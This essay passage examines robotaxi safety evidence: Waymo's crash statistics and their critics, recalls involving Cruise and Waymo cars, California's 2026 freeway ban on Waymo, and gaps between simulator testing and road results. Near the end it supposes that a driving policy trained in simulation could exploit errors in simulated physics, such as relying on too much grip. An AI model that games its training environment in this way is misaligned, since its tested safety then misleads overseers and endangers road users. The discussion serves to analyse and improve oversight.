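The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, is more critical. The notes to its podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) mention criticism that Waymo's statistics leave out crashes with pedestrians and cyclists and rely on outdated configurations. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with the published figures, which include reductions of 93% in crashes involving pedestrians and 86% in those involving cyclists. The second is stronger, because an average over several years mixes old software with new, so a dangerous update could take a long time to show up in it.

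An average can also hide a higher crash rate on one kind of road. Waymo's passenger service began on city streets and reached freeways later, so most of the miles behind the 95% figure probably come from slower roads. A low overall crash rate is weak evidence of safety in freeway work zones.

Waymo usually responds to critics by pointing to this record. It publishes crash data that outsiders can download, which is more than many companies offer. Outsiders can use the data to recalculate the crash rates, but not to check the simulator.

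### What went wrong on the road

In several recalls, the company named a fault in how its software predicted the movement of other vehicles. In March 2023 a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of a San Francisco bus that had two sections joined by a hinge. Cruise said its software had predicted the movement of the rear section from that of the front section, which the car could no longer see. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo said in its recall report that the software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go.

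A simple traffic simulator that models each vehicle as a rigid rectangle moving in the direction it faces could easily miss both cases, because such a rectangle cannot bend in the middle like the bus or travel backwards at an angle like the pickup. Neither company has published enough to show whether its simulator had this limitation.

In other cases, the software misjudged an object or event. In May 2024, a Waymo car drove slowly into a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to the recall, the software had assigned the pole too low a damage score, so it underestimated how serious hitting the pole would be. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

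Waymo's school-bus recall is harder to classify. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times in autumn 2025 when Waymo's cars passed such buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation after a similar event in Atlanta. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December to correct the software.

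According to the recall, some cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. That suggests they detected the bus but misread its signals or decided wrongly when to leave. Waymo said its car in Atlanta had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop sign, which would make perception the problem. The school district reported more violations after Waymo said it had updated the software, so either any tests the company ran on its first corrections did not show that they were incomplete, or the company did not act on the results.

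The same thing happened with freeway work zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and that its June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. The company later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

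On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The restriction covers both of Waymo's permits, one for its public service and one for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too. The company replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101, and called the episodes largely isolated.

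The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Public accounts do not establish whether perception or decision-making failed. The EU's list of driving tests includes roadworks marked with cones and signs, and stops ordered by traffic officers, so a scenario missing from the tests is not the obvious explanation. It is still possible, because a test could include roadworks but leave out the particular layout that the cars mishandled.

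Even with a perfect simulator, a simulated test with no failures would not rule out repeated failures like these. If the software enters none of 3,000 simulated work zones, its true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet that passed 200 such zones a day would enter one about every five days.

| Case | Most likely kind of cause | How clear the cause is |
|---|---|---|
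| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | Traffic behaviour | Company named it |
| Cruise and the dragged pedestrian, 2023 | Perception of the collision | Company named it |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | Traffic behaviour, in an unusual situation | Company named it |
| Waymo and the utility pole, 2024 | Judgement of the object's danger | Company named it |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Decision or perception | Partly clear |
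| Waymo and freeway work zones, 2026 | Perception or decision | Unclear |
| Waymo and the police traffic break, 2026 | Traffic behaviour, perception or decision | Unclear |

The documented failures involve cones, buses, poles and unusual vehicles, often at low speed. None of these cases traces to vehicle physics, and no public report appears to link a road failure to a policy that exploited simulated physics. If such exploits were common in deployed cars, we would expect reports of cars that cornered too fast or braked too late on wet roads. Waymo also has a separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits, which could stop some exploits from reaching the road.

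The absence of a known case is still limited evidence. A recall report describes what the car did and how the company changed the software, but it need not explain how the policy learned the behaviour. If a policy braked late because it had learned to rely on too much simulated grip, an engineer might report only the late braking. If the policy is a single large network, even the company might not find the cause. Japan raised this problem in the UN talks, listing difficulties in reproducing such a system's behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident.

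### What companies do not publish

Outsiders can count crashes but can seldom compare the counts with a simulator's predictions. Waymo writes that its cars cover millions of road miles a week and that it examines tens of billions in simulation. It uses closed-loop simulation to test, validate and improve its software, and says that this also makes reinforcement learning possible. Errors in a simulator may therefore affect both training and testing. Waymo also describes an AI critic that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road, so that the software is not "grading its own homework". The critic can flag bad driving in the simulator, but it cannot detect a collision that the simulator failed to produce.

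A useful disclosure would include a table of verdicts for a random sample of matched tests, with the software and simulator versions. It would also give the simulator's measured errors in braking, perception and traffic, and the cases where it predicted a pass but the car failed. Companies rarely publish any of this. Some of their reasons are understandable, since the data could help competitors or lawyers, but the public sees only successful demonstrations and a list of accidents.

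The EU's rules come close to requiring the missing comparison. Each year the manufacturer must send the approval authority a report showing that its vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the safety assessed before launch. The authority shares this report with other authorities and the Commission, but the reporting rules do not require anyone to publish it.

Before returning to freeways in 2026, Waymo could have publicly forecast how often its corrected software would enter a closed work zone, and stated whether that forecast came from simulation, a test track or supervised driving. The November incidents would then have tested the forecast as well as the cars.
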